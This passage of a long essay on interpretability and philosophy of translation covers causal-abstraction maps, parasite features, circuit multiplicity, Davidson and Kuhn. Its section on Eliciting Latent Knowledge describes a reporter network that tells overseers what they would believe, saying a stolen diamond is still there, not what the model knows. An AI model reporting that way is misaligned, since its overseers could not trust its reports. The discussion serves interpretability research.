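5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

These five assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost certainly holds for standard language models before training, if we ignore rounding, and the researchers found no violations among 1.28 million inputs to their small network. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. None of the assumptions requires the network to use the algorithm in question.

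A toy network shows how the proof works. It takes two coins as input and outputs yes if they show the same side. One layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and the network outputs yes whenever this number is positive. The second is a number from 1 to 4 that identifies the input, but it has no effect on later layers. With H for heads and T for tails, the activations are (1, 1) for HH, (−1, 2) for HT, (−1, 3) for TH and (1, 4) for TT.

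By this layer, the network has already compared the two coins, and the result is the only number it still uses. We would therefore be wrong to conclude that the layer represents the first coin and that the network goes on to compare it with the second.

1. We convert each activation into its identifying number written twice, so HH becomes (1, 1), HT (2, 2), TH (3, 3) and TT (4, 4). We let the first entry stand for the first coin. It does carry that information, since 1 and 2 mean heads and 3 and 4 mean tails.
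2. A swap takes the first entry from the source input and the second from the base input, the one being altered. With HH as the base and TT as the source, the result is (4, 1). No input produces this code by itself, and it identifies both inputs.
3. The algorithm would now compare the source's first coin, tails, with the base's second coin, heads, and answer no. We therefore convert (4, 1) back into an activation that makes the network answer no, such as (−1, 41).
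4. We treat the other eleven mixed codes in the same way, choosing 1 or −1 to give the answer we need and a second number that we haven't used before. The remaining codes and activations can be paired off however we like.

| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Activation if the variable is the first coin | Activation if it is the second coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | TT | (4, 1) | (−1, 41), no | (−1, 41), no |
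| HH | HT | (2, 1) | (1, 21), yes | (−1, 21), no |
| HT | TH | (3, 2) | (1, 32), yes | (1, 32), yes |
| TT | HT | (2, 4) | (−1, 24), no | (1, 24), yes |

Every swap now gives the algorithm's answer, so the accuracy is 100%. The last column achieves the same accuracy for a rival algorithm whose variable is the second coin. In both cases we compared the coins ourselves when we wrote the conversion table, and the network only answered yes to positive numbers. The general proof builds a similar table for an endless list of inputs, which is possible because more activations produce each answer than any list could contain.

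### What happens with trained and untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore looked for such maps in Pythia, a family of small open language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people and breaks off as one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

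Using a non-linear map, the researchers aligned the algorithm with language models whose weights were still random, and reached 100% accuracy. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do it. The researchers also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the random versions.

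The kind of map needed changed with training. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same result but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to compute the first formula's steps and others to compute the second's, so they knew which steps each network used. Linear maps could tell the two kinds of network apart. For a network trained on the first formula, accuracy was 100% for that formula and about 75% for the other. For a network trained on the second, accuracy was 100% for its own formula and about 65%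 for the other. With non-linear maps, which are more powerful, this difference almost disappeared, even though the networks really did work differently.

Testing on new cases can reveal when the map, rather than the network, produces the match. In the main experiment, the sentences used to train and test the map contained the same people's names. When the researchers tested with new names, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but remained perfect on the trained one. A conversion table like the one for the coins has no entries for unfamiliar inputs, so a map that still works on them probably relies on something the network learned. This result covers only one task and one model size, but it is the study's best evidence that a match can reflect the network itself.

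Training also does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees. In the task with two pairs, the researchers tried an algorithm that merely copies the first item and uses it later. Accuracy stayed near chance (50%), even with non-linear maps. The map reached over 99% on a training set of only 1,000 examples, but never exceeded 55% on one of 1.28 million. The guaranteed map was apparently too complicated for the network that had to learn it.

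### Many explanations of one small network

Rival interpretations can also arise without very flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or looking for A without B and for B without A. The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate its possible explanations.

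They first looked for circuits, parts of a network that give the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons computed, for 45,543 explanations in all. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where every swap gave the right result. They found 159, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but left many.

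These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could contain both copies. Their test for a circuit also shows only that part of the network could do the job alone, and the whole network may not rely on that part. The disagreement is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms both pass every swap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

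Work in 2026 examined the question in language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that they carry out the same function. If so, the choice between them hardly matters for translation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of method and found they were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and giving it a value from another input, also led to completely different conclusions about the same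 neurons.

### Two reporters that agree on everything we can check

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a practical form of this problem. They imagined a model that guards a diamond in a room and predicts what a security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the model's internal states and answers questions in English about the room. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they can check.

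Two different reporters would perform perfectly in that training. One translates what the model has inferred about the room. The other uses the same internal states to predict what a person would say after watching the camera footage. They agree whenever the person would be right. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the predictor reports that it is still there.

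Both reporters have full access to the model's internals, so access doesn't favour either. There is a fact about whether the diamond is there, and only one reporter gets it right, so this isn't Quine's indeterminacy. But nobody has the right answers for the cases where the two would disagree. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered rewarding simpler reporters, but saw that this could backfire. If the model's picture of the world is very unlike ours, predicting a person's answer might be simpler than translating.

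### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps would rule out both false readings of the coin network. Under a linear map, copying a variable from one input to another changes the activation by some amount, and copying it the other way changes the activation by the opposite amount. But copying between HT and TH must change the answer from no to yes in both directions, so both copies must raise the first neuron's activation, which is impossible under a linear map. A linear map does find the variable the network really uses, which is whether the coins match.

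An interpreter who allows only linear maps may miss variables that are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear maps can also lead an interpreter to find variables that aren't there, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*.

A simplified sentence model illustrates their argument. One of its internal numbers determines the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Another number is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman, and it has no effect on the verb. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both give −1 on the first number. A linear map can link the two numbers so that changing the second changes the first by the same amount. Copying the woman's gender into the man's sentence then raises the second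 number by 2 and the first from −1 to 1, so the model writes "are". The model appears to use a plural verb for a single woman, although it never does so in normal operation. The researchers found a map with this effect in a real Pythia model, and they call such a false discovery a parasite feature.

Some parasites are plausible, unlike the idea that a model makes verbs plural for women. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers had proposed that language models do this too. *Parasite Features* describes a linear map in Llama 3.1 that appeared to isolate the carried one. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Models can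 sometimes make up for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model adds without using those dimensions. These maps also worked on examples held back from training, so success on new cases doesn't rule out a parasite.

Researchers can investigate whether a network stores a particular variable in a linear form and then uses it, for instance by removing the variable. But the rule that only linear maps count is an assumption about how networks store information, so an interpreter who relies on it can't then cite the results as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards the linear view because the accuracy of their linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely than that of their nonlinear maps, but they acknowledge that they couldn't justify this intuition.

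Using simplicity as a criterion also involves both discovery and choice. If we fix the measure of complexity and find that a trained model needs a simpler map than a random one, we have discovered something about the model, because only its weights have changed. But we choose how simple a map must be before we accept it as a translation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy, and an earlier debate about probes didn't produce one either. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't identify a single explanation, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one extra node.

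### Natural properties

Lewis would probably have answered that a constraint was missing. He wrote in 1974 that a proof that all the known constraints on interpreting a person allowed two perfect but substantially different solutions would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that if two interpretations otherwise fit equally well, the correct one is the one that assigns the more natural properties, meaning those that group things that really resemble each other rather than arbitrary collections.

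The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a useful test case, the property "grue". In one version, something is grue if someone first examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. Every green object ever shown to a network is therefore also grue, so a feature that responds to all of them fits both properties. On Lewis's view, the feature represents green because green is the more natural property, even if nothing inside the network makes green a better fit than grue.

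Putnam objected that a perverse interpreter could reinterpret the sentence "words refer to natural properties", as in the weekday example. Lewis replied that the constraint is on reference itself, which has to favour natural properties whatever anyone says about it, rather than another sentence for the interpreter to make true. This answer is coherent, but it depends on two claims that an experiment on a network can't establish: that some properties are more natural than others, and that this affects what words and patterns stand for.

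If Lewis is right, we discover the constraint rather than choose it, although it is a fact about the world and not about the network. It wouldn't necessarily favour human concepts. Lewis thought that the longer a property's definition in terms of fundamental physics, the less natural the property is. By that standard "polite" is very unnatural, and some distinction in a network might be more natural. The correct interpretation could then be one that people have no word for.

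Nobody can write out such definitions for "polite" or for a pattern in a language model, so in practice an interpreter would have to judge naturalness by what people find natural. That standard would tend to lead the interpreter to familiar human concepts, whatever the network represented.

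## Davidson's argument that an untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense

Davidson thought that interpreters must start from their own concepts and beliefs. In a lecture he gave in December 1973 and published the next year, he argued that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme that nobody could translate into our terms.

Davidson's target was conceptual relativism, the view that what counts as real depends on one's conceptual scheme, so that people with different schemes may have no beliefs in common. He noticed that relativists describe their own examples with surprising ease. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English contain such different pictures of the world that they cannot "be calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn likewise used modern language to describe how things looked before a scientific revolution. Relativists speak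 of different points of view, but these make sense only if there is a common map on which to place them, and relativists deny that there is one.

### Why "true but untranslatable" has no content

Davidson's argument against complete failure of translation has seven steps:

1. People share a scheme if their languages translate into one another, so a scheme different from ours would come with a language we couldn't translate. We can't compare schemes in some more direct way, because nobody can put their language aside and still think.
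2. To make sense of such a case, we need a way to tell that something is a language without translating it. Relativists suggest that a language stands in a certain relation to the world or to experience. They usually describe this relation as either organising or fitting.
3. Organising doesn't help. To organise a wardrobe is to arrange the things in it, so a language could organise the world only by dealing with separate things. If we can say what those things are, we already share many concepts with its speakers. The same is true of experience, which we would have to divide into familiar events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe.
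4. Fitting is a matter of whole sentences and theories. A theory fits experience if all possible evidence, past, present and future, supports it. Davidson held that this is just a longer way to say that the theory is true.
5. A foreign scheme would then be one whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. The word "largely" allows people who share a scheme to disagree about details.
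6. We have no understanding of truth, as it applies to a language, that is independent of translation.
7. The phrase "largely true but untranslatable" therefore doesn't describe anything we can make sense of.

Someone who shares Quine's view of physics might object to the fourth step. If a theory of curved space and a theory of flat space with a hidden force both fit all possible observations, but only one is true, then fitting the evidence isn't the same as being true. A relativist could then define a foreign scheme as one that fits all the evidence but that we can't translate. This definition avoids the word "true", but it would be hard to apply, because we can't tell whether evidence supports a sentence unless we know what the sentence means.

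To link truth with translation, Davidson used a test for theories of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski had proposed, called Convention T. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language L must entail, for every sentence of L, a statement of this form:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

We replace *s* with a description of the sentence, such as the sentence in quotation marks. We replace *p* with the sentence itself if L is English, and with an English translation if it isn't. A theory of truth for German must therefore entail that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

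Each statement of this kind looks trivial, but together the statements for English settle exactly which English sentences the word "true" applies to. Tarski's test doesn't provide one definition of truth for all languages, since each language needs its own theory. Davidson still thought the test captured our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. The test relies on translation into a language we know. If we couldn't translate a sentence, we would have nothing to put after "if and only if".

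### Belief, meaning and charity

A relativist might make the weaker claim that only part of a language is untranslatable. If we could translate much of a language, we could use the shared part to describe how the rest differs. Davidson had a separate argument against this weaker claim, which starts from the problem of interpreting a speaker from scratch.

The interpreter's basic evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. This is like trying to find two numbers when you know only their sum.

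Davidson's everyday example uses two similar sailing boats, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We reinterpret the word to avoid attributing an implausible mistake.

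Davidson argued that an interpreter who doesn't yet know what any word of a language means can begin only by assuming general agreement with its speakers. If the speakers hold a sentence true whenever the interpreter thinks it is raining, the interpreter's first guess should be that the sentence means it is raining. This is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take most of the speakers' beliefs to be true and reasonable. The rule allows for errors the interpreter can explain, such as mistaking a bush for a dog in the dark.

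Davidson saw charity as a condition of understanding anyone, rather than a gamble on other people's good sense. He argued that it can't lead an interpreter into massive error at the start, because nobody can identify a mistake until they have matched the speaker's sentences with their own.

Suppose some islanders accept a sentence that we would translate as "Whales are fish". We could say that they have a false belief about whales, or that their word covers everything that swims in the sea and so expresses a different concept from ours. Further questions might make one description more convenient, but Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to locate the difference in their concepts rather than their beliefs. Both descriptions also become clearer as we find more that we and the islanders agree on. A partial difference in schemes is therefore no more radical than a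 difference of opinion, and we can make sense of it only against a background of agreement.

Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. But he also denied that all speakers share a single scheme, arguing that if we can't make sense of the claim that schemes differ, we can't make sense of the claim that there is only one. He wanted to abandon the distinction between a scheme and an uninterpreted reality. He thought this left objective truth intact, since how things are would still make our sentences true or false.

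He also accepted small gaps between languages. One language may have a simple predicate for a group of things for which another has no predicate at all. We can recognise such a gap if the two languages otherwise deal with the same objects.

One half of the argument may succeed even if the other fails. Hough (2001), in *Davidson's Third Dogma*, reads the attack on the distinction between scheme and content as independent of charity, and doubts that charity can answer a sceptic who suspects that most of our beliefs are false. On this reading, a relativist who rejects charity still has to answer the argument from truth and translation.

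### Nine-year-olds, Saturnians and dinosaurs

The philosopher Thomas Nagel named Davidson as an opponent in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs Nagel's objection. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never grasp many truths that other adults understand. There might also be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs, and they might grasp truths that we never could. Nagel thought it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what we can think about. A philosopher among the people with a mental age of nine could repeat Davidson's seven steps and conclude, wrongly it seems, that it made no sense to suppose there were truths their language couldn't express.

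Edward defends Davidson with a story about chess. A child who knows the rules sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will, except in simpler positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move". A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond their understanding. Davidson needs to claim only that the truths known to superior beings can be translated into English, and he can admit that humans might be unable to follow them.

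This defence works for truths that are merely complicated. It is less convincing for the nine-year-olds, who may have no word for a mathematical limit and no ability to learn one. We could also translate everything they say, but they couldn't do the same for us. Davidson set such asymmetries aside at the start of his paper, but they matter here because we can give examples of truths that the nine-year-olds' language can't express. We can't give such examples for English, but the nine-year-olds' case helps us understand what it would mean for English to have similar limits.

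Davidson considered an objection about a chain of translators. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we couldn't. If the chain were long enough, small differences might add up to a language entirely foreign to us. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had understood him.

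That doubt seems forced if our translations of Saturnian have worked well. A better reply is that if the Saturnian translates a Plutonian sentence into a Saturnian one that we can translate, we have an English translation of the Plutonian sentence too. The chain leads to an untranslatable language only if something is lost at each link. Suppose each language can express nine-tenths of what reaches it. After ten links about 35% is left, and after 44 links less than 1%. Each loss is small enough for the speakers on either side to recognise, which is the kind of gap that Davidson accepted. The chain therefore gives some sense to the idea of a completely untranslatable language, even though no single speaker could compare its two ends. We would have to rely on testimony about the far end, which would also have lost something at every link.

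Critics have also accused Davidson of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim is meaningless if no possible evidence could support it. He seems to argue that because we could never recognise an untranslatable language, it makes no sense to suppose that one exists. Inferences of this kind are often bad. For example, nobody will ever find out whether the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even, but the question makes sense.

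Davidson had considered a short argument that invites this charge. The argument is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He agreed with the conclusion but said it needed a proper argument, since otherwise it would just make translatability part of the definition of a language. His own argument relies on the concept of truth rather than on what we could detect. We understand the question about dinosaurs because we know what it would be for their number to be odd, but we don't know what it would be for an untranslatable sentence to be true, even if someone tells us that it is.

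This answer depends on the appeal to Convention T, Tarski's test for what an English speaker's theory of truth for another language must contain. English speakers can't state such a theory for a language they can't translate, but its own speakers might be able to state one in their terms. Davidson needs a further argument to show that the untranslatable sentences could not be true. He made a good case that we could never identify a wholly untranslatable language and say what made its sentences true, but a weaker one that no such language could exist.

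Even if the argument succeeds, it may not rule out languages with a very different structure. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, believes that such languages are possible, including some whose sentences don't apply predicates to things as ours do. Davidson later claimed that we can't understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, but Eklund finds no support for this claim beyond the way familiar languages work, and denies that the 1974 argument supports it. Convention T requires a translation of each whole sentence but doesn't restrict how a sentence is built.

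### Whether language models have a world of their own

A language model is in one way an easy case for charity. If we take its English words to mean what they normally mean, most of its factual statements are sensible and true, because it learned from text by people who knew a good deal about the world. But charity applies to the sentences a speaker holds true, and it isn't clear which sentences a model holds true, if any. It will write a false sentence in a story, or argue for a false claim if asked. An interpreter could count only the statements the model makes consistently in answer to plain questions.

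Philosophers disagree about whether such consistency would amount to belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people feel compelled to treat language models as if they had inner lives like ours, and examines arguments meant to debunk this response. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider dispute about these models' abilities to old disagreements about what language and cognition are.

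M. Beatrice Fazi thinks a model's language comes from a kind of world, though not from ours. *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) starts from Kant's idea of synthesis, the activity by which a mind combines separate impressions into an ordered whole. Fazi holds that a language model does something similar with text. Because the model has no senses, the whole it builds is "not the world as such but a world". It can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but can't connect either with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

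Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against the view that a language model contains a self-enclosed world. Such a world would be a conceptual scheme, and nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to show that it is separate from ours. Denson points out that language models are particularly good at translation, and that we can recognise their inventions and mistakes only because we understand most of what they write as being about things we know. He thinks we can interpret this text without attributing any beliefs to the model. The beliefs of the people who wrote the training text don't pass into the model one by one, but together they shape what it writes and connect it to the world we share.

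Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that a model builds "a representational world within" instead of referring to the world outside.

The two may disagree more about reference than about translation. A novel set in an invented town is easy to translate, although the town's name refers to no real place. Similarly, we might be able to translate all of a model's sentences perfectly without knowing whether its word "sea" refers to real seas. Davidson's argument counts against an untranslatable world inside the model, but Denson needs more than that to show that the model's words are about our world.

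Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that there is anything to translate. Their argument begins with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, because what she intended determines what she said, even though another reading would make her statement true. The example shows why an interpreter can't always choose the true reading. It is compatible with Davidson's principle of charity, which allows for errors that we can explain.

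Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language. They hold that words have a particular meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, which needn't be conscious. It is enough that the speaker has a concept that corresponds to the word and uses the word because of that concept. They argue that language models have no such concepts, because a model processes numerical codes for fragments of text and learns only to predict which fragment comes next. They think that when we find meaning in a model's output, we are pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can learn a lot from it.

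Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something very different by them. A model trained on this community's writing would have the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on ours. They conclude that training doesn't respond to meaning. An externalist, who thinks that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings and history, could reply that the models still differ in what matters, which is the community their words come from. For example, a person who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because other people use the name for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a reference requires an intention to use the name as others do, so the dispute again depends on what is inside the model.

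The evidence here supports Hattiangadi and Schoubye less than they suggest. They say that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment. That is true of the first stage of processing, but activations in later layers also depend on the surrounding words. Replacing Claude's internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby changed the sport it named, so the pattern looks much like a concept that explains the choice of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such lists of numbers have many possible interpretations. But patterns of nerve activity do too, so this reply doesn't show that people can mean something and models can't.

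If they are right, a model's replies can't reveal an untranslatable scheme, because those replies don't belong to a language. The model's internal patterns might still reveal one, since they can track features of the world whether or not the model means anything by its words.

### Networks that produce no sentences

The network that learned to play Othello produces moves, which can be legal or good but not true or false, and playing a move isn't the same as holding a sentence true. A network trained on proteins might predict a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. That prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, but researchers chose its format and already know how to read it. Charity, as Davidson described it, applies to sentences, and neither network produces any.

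The study of internal patterns involves something similar to charity. Davidson's interpreter matches a sentence with a condition that usually holds when the speaker accepts it, and researchers label a feature by matching it with a condition that usually holds when the feature is active. The researchers who fitted probes to the Othello network looked for patterns that matched the actual positions of the pieces, so they assumed that the network mostly tracked the board correctly. The similarity is limited, because an interpreter of speech can also check how a sentence combines with "not" and "and", and what the speaker infers from it. A single feature usually provides much less evidence of this kind.

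Charity also depends on what the interpreter knows. Davidson specified that the conditions must hold in the interpreter's own opinion. This is no problem for Othello, because anyone can look at the board. But suppose a protein network tracked a chemical regularity that no biologist knew about. The researchers would have no opinion about when the regularity was present, so they couldn't match the network's pattern with it. They might dismiss the pattern as noise, or label it as a familiar property that often occurred alongside the regularity. To interpret the pattern correctly, they would have to discover the regularity, perhaps by studying the network. Charity is therefore least useful where a network has learned something that people don't yet know.

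It is also unclear whether the argument applies to activations. Davidson identified schemes with languages, and he doubted that we could attribute complex beliefs to a speaker whose words we couldn't translate. One could conclude that his argument applies only to languages. Or one could use his link between thought and language to deny that an untranslatable pattern of activations is a concept. Denson is close to the first position. He says that there is no translation between a model's lists of numbers and our words, but no failure of translation either, because we have no reason to think that the calculations are a use of language. He compares them to the electrical and chemical activity of a brain, which makes speech possible but isn't itself speech.

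Even if researchers refused to call a pattern a concept, they would still be unable to say what the nameless direction stands for. But the network's scheme would have something in common with theirs. They know what went into the network, whether text, board positions or amino acids, and they can describe those inputs in their own language. It makes sense to say that a network organises its inputs differently from people because we can already tell those inputs apart, as we can the clothes in a wardrobe we organise.

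Common ground of this kind lets us make sense of a gap in translation, but it doesn't supply the missing translation. Davidson allowed that one language may have a predicate that another lacks, and a single feature with no English description would be similar. His argument doesn't guarantee that people could find a phrase for the feature, or learn to use the phrase if they found one.

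## Kuhn's incommensurability and categories that cut across ours

Davidson accepted that one language may lack a word that another has. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that some of these gaps are hard to fill because the missing word would conflict with words the language already has. He also thought that people could learn to understand such a word fully. If he was right on both points, researchers might learn to use a network's category without being able to translate it.

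### How Kuhn narrowed the idea

Kuhn started from passages in old scientific books that seemed to make no sense. He came to think that modern readers misread them by giving some of the words their modern meanings. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he cites Aristotle's physics, where the word translated as "motion" covers every change from one state to another, not only changes of place.

In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each began to call certain pairs of theories "incommensurable". Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that they meant the vocabulary of one theory could not define all the terms of the other. The word comes from mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths as precisely as we like, and Kuhn later used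 this fact to answer readers who thought he had declared rival theories incomparable.

Those readers had some excuse, because Kuhn used "incommensurability" for several differences at once in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists on either side of a revolution disagreed about which problems a theory had to solve, and they used the same words with different meanings. For example, mass is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn also wrote that the two groups worked in different worlds, in a sense he said he couldn't explain further.

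*Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) traces how much of this Kuhn dropped. By the 1970s he had restricted incommensurability to language, so disagreements about standards no longer counted. In 1983 he restricted it again, to small groups of terms that are usually defined through one another. He said he had meant this local version all along, but Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), Kuhn considered only words for kinds of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version taxonomic incommensurability, to distinguish it from disputes about method.

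Kuhn also gave up the idea that instruments could be incommensurable independently of language. He decided that students learn what a spring balance measures as part of learning the word "force". He never entirely gave up the idea that different scientific communities work in different worlds. He still thought that the kinds a community recognizes limit what its members can experience and report, but he denied that anyone invents the world and held that evidence from it can always refute a bad hypothesis.

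### Why a cross-cutting kind can't simply be added

Kind terms are words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". In English they are roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an", either alone or in a phrase such as "a gold ring". Kuhn's mature argument runs as follows:

1. People who know a kind term know that it names a kind. This is part of what the word means.
2. Two kinds in the same language can share members only if one kind contains the other. All dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat. Kuhn called this the no-overlap principle.
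3. Two communities can divide the same things differently. For followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, the planets included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. For followers of Copernicus, they included the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. Mars was a planet for both.
4. Suppose the Copernicans add Ptolemy's kind to their language as "wanderer". Mars is now both a planet and a wanderer, the Earth is only a planet, and the Sun is only a wanderer. The two kinds overlap and neither contains the other, so the principle rules the new word out.
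5. The Copernicans must therefore either redraw their own kinds or keep the foreign word separate from them. Until they do one or the other, they can't state what a follower of Ptolemy meant by "planets travel around the earth".

Communities sometimes change how they sort things into kinds. The platypus lays eggs and suckles its young, and zoologists who call it a mammal don't mean quite what the word meant before anyone knew of such an animal.

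The principle is plausible for dogs and cats because each kind term carries expectations, and an animal of both kinds would raise conflicting ones. But many English nouns overlap harmlessly. Some dogs are pets and some are not, yet "dog" and "pet" both follow "a", as Kuhn's grammatical test for kind terms requires. Kuhn admitted that this test was only approximate and that some terms need further tests. Without a better test, we risk counting a word as a kind term only when it obeys the principle.

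*Is Intraducibilidad Possible Between Languages?* rebuilds the argument without such a test. It starts from the claim that every language has some sentences that people must accept to count as competent speakers. A translation fails if it would commit them to something incompatible with those sentences. For instance, if someone denied that the Earth is a planet, we might doubt that they had learned the Copernican word "planet". The difficulty then becomes deciding which sentences speakers must accept.

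Kuhn also took an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no word that covers exactly what English speakers call a mat, so a French speaker might say *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, depending on the mat. Whenever "The cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the scene, but Kuhn held that no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations. A French speaker could get very close by joining several nouns with "or", but this would present one English kind as a list of several French ones. That seems a small loss, and Kuhn's cases would hardly matter if they were all like this one.

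Kuhn's scientific cases are more serious because their terms have to be learned together. Physics students can't learn Newton's "mass" and "weight" from definitions alone, so they learn them from worked examples, along with laws that use both words. Kuhn described two ways to do this. Some students might take it as given that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by observation. Others might do the reverse. Both groups would apply the words to the same things and understand one another completely. They would disagree only if the Moon, say, stopped moving as predicted, because each group would be willing to revise only the law it had learned by observation. If both laws had to change, the words would have to change too.

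### Phlogiston, sentence by sentence

Most chemists in the mid-eighteenth century believed that things burn because they contain phlogiston, an ingredient that escapes into the air during burning. They thought a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. They also thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powdery substance called a calx. In their view, strong heat drove the phlogiston out and left the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal, which was rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal.

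Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory reversed this account. In his view, a burning substance takes in oxygen from the air. Metals are elements, and what the older chemists called a calx is a compound of a metal with oxygen.

In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which things burned unusually well. The calx had become metal, so he inferred that it had absorbed phlogiston and that the gas was air with its phlogiston removed, which he called dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier learned from him how to make it and later named it oxygen.

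It is tempting to translate Priestley's phrase as "oxygen", and in some sentences this works.

| Priestley's chemistry | Closest version in oxygen chemistry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heating the red calx of mercury gives off dephlogisticated air | Heating mercury oxide gives off oxygen | True, and about the same gas |
| Candles burn brightly in dephlogisticated air | Candles burn brightly in oxygen | True, and about the same gas |
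| Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston | Oxygen is air that has lost its phlogiston | A definition has become a mistake |
| Burning wood releases its phlogiston | None | Oxygen chemistry has no such ingredient |

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" case by case. It meant oxygen when Priestley was talking about the gas in his jar, but when he was explaining his theory, it meant air without phlogiston and referred to nothing.

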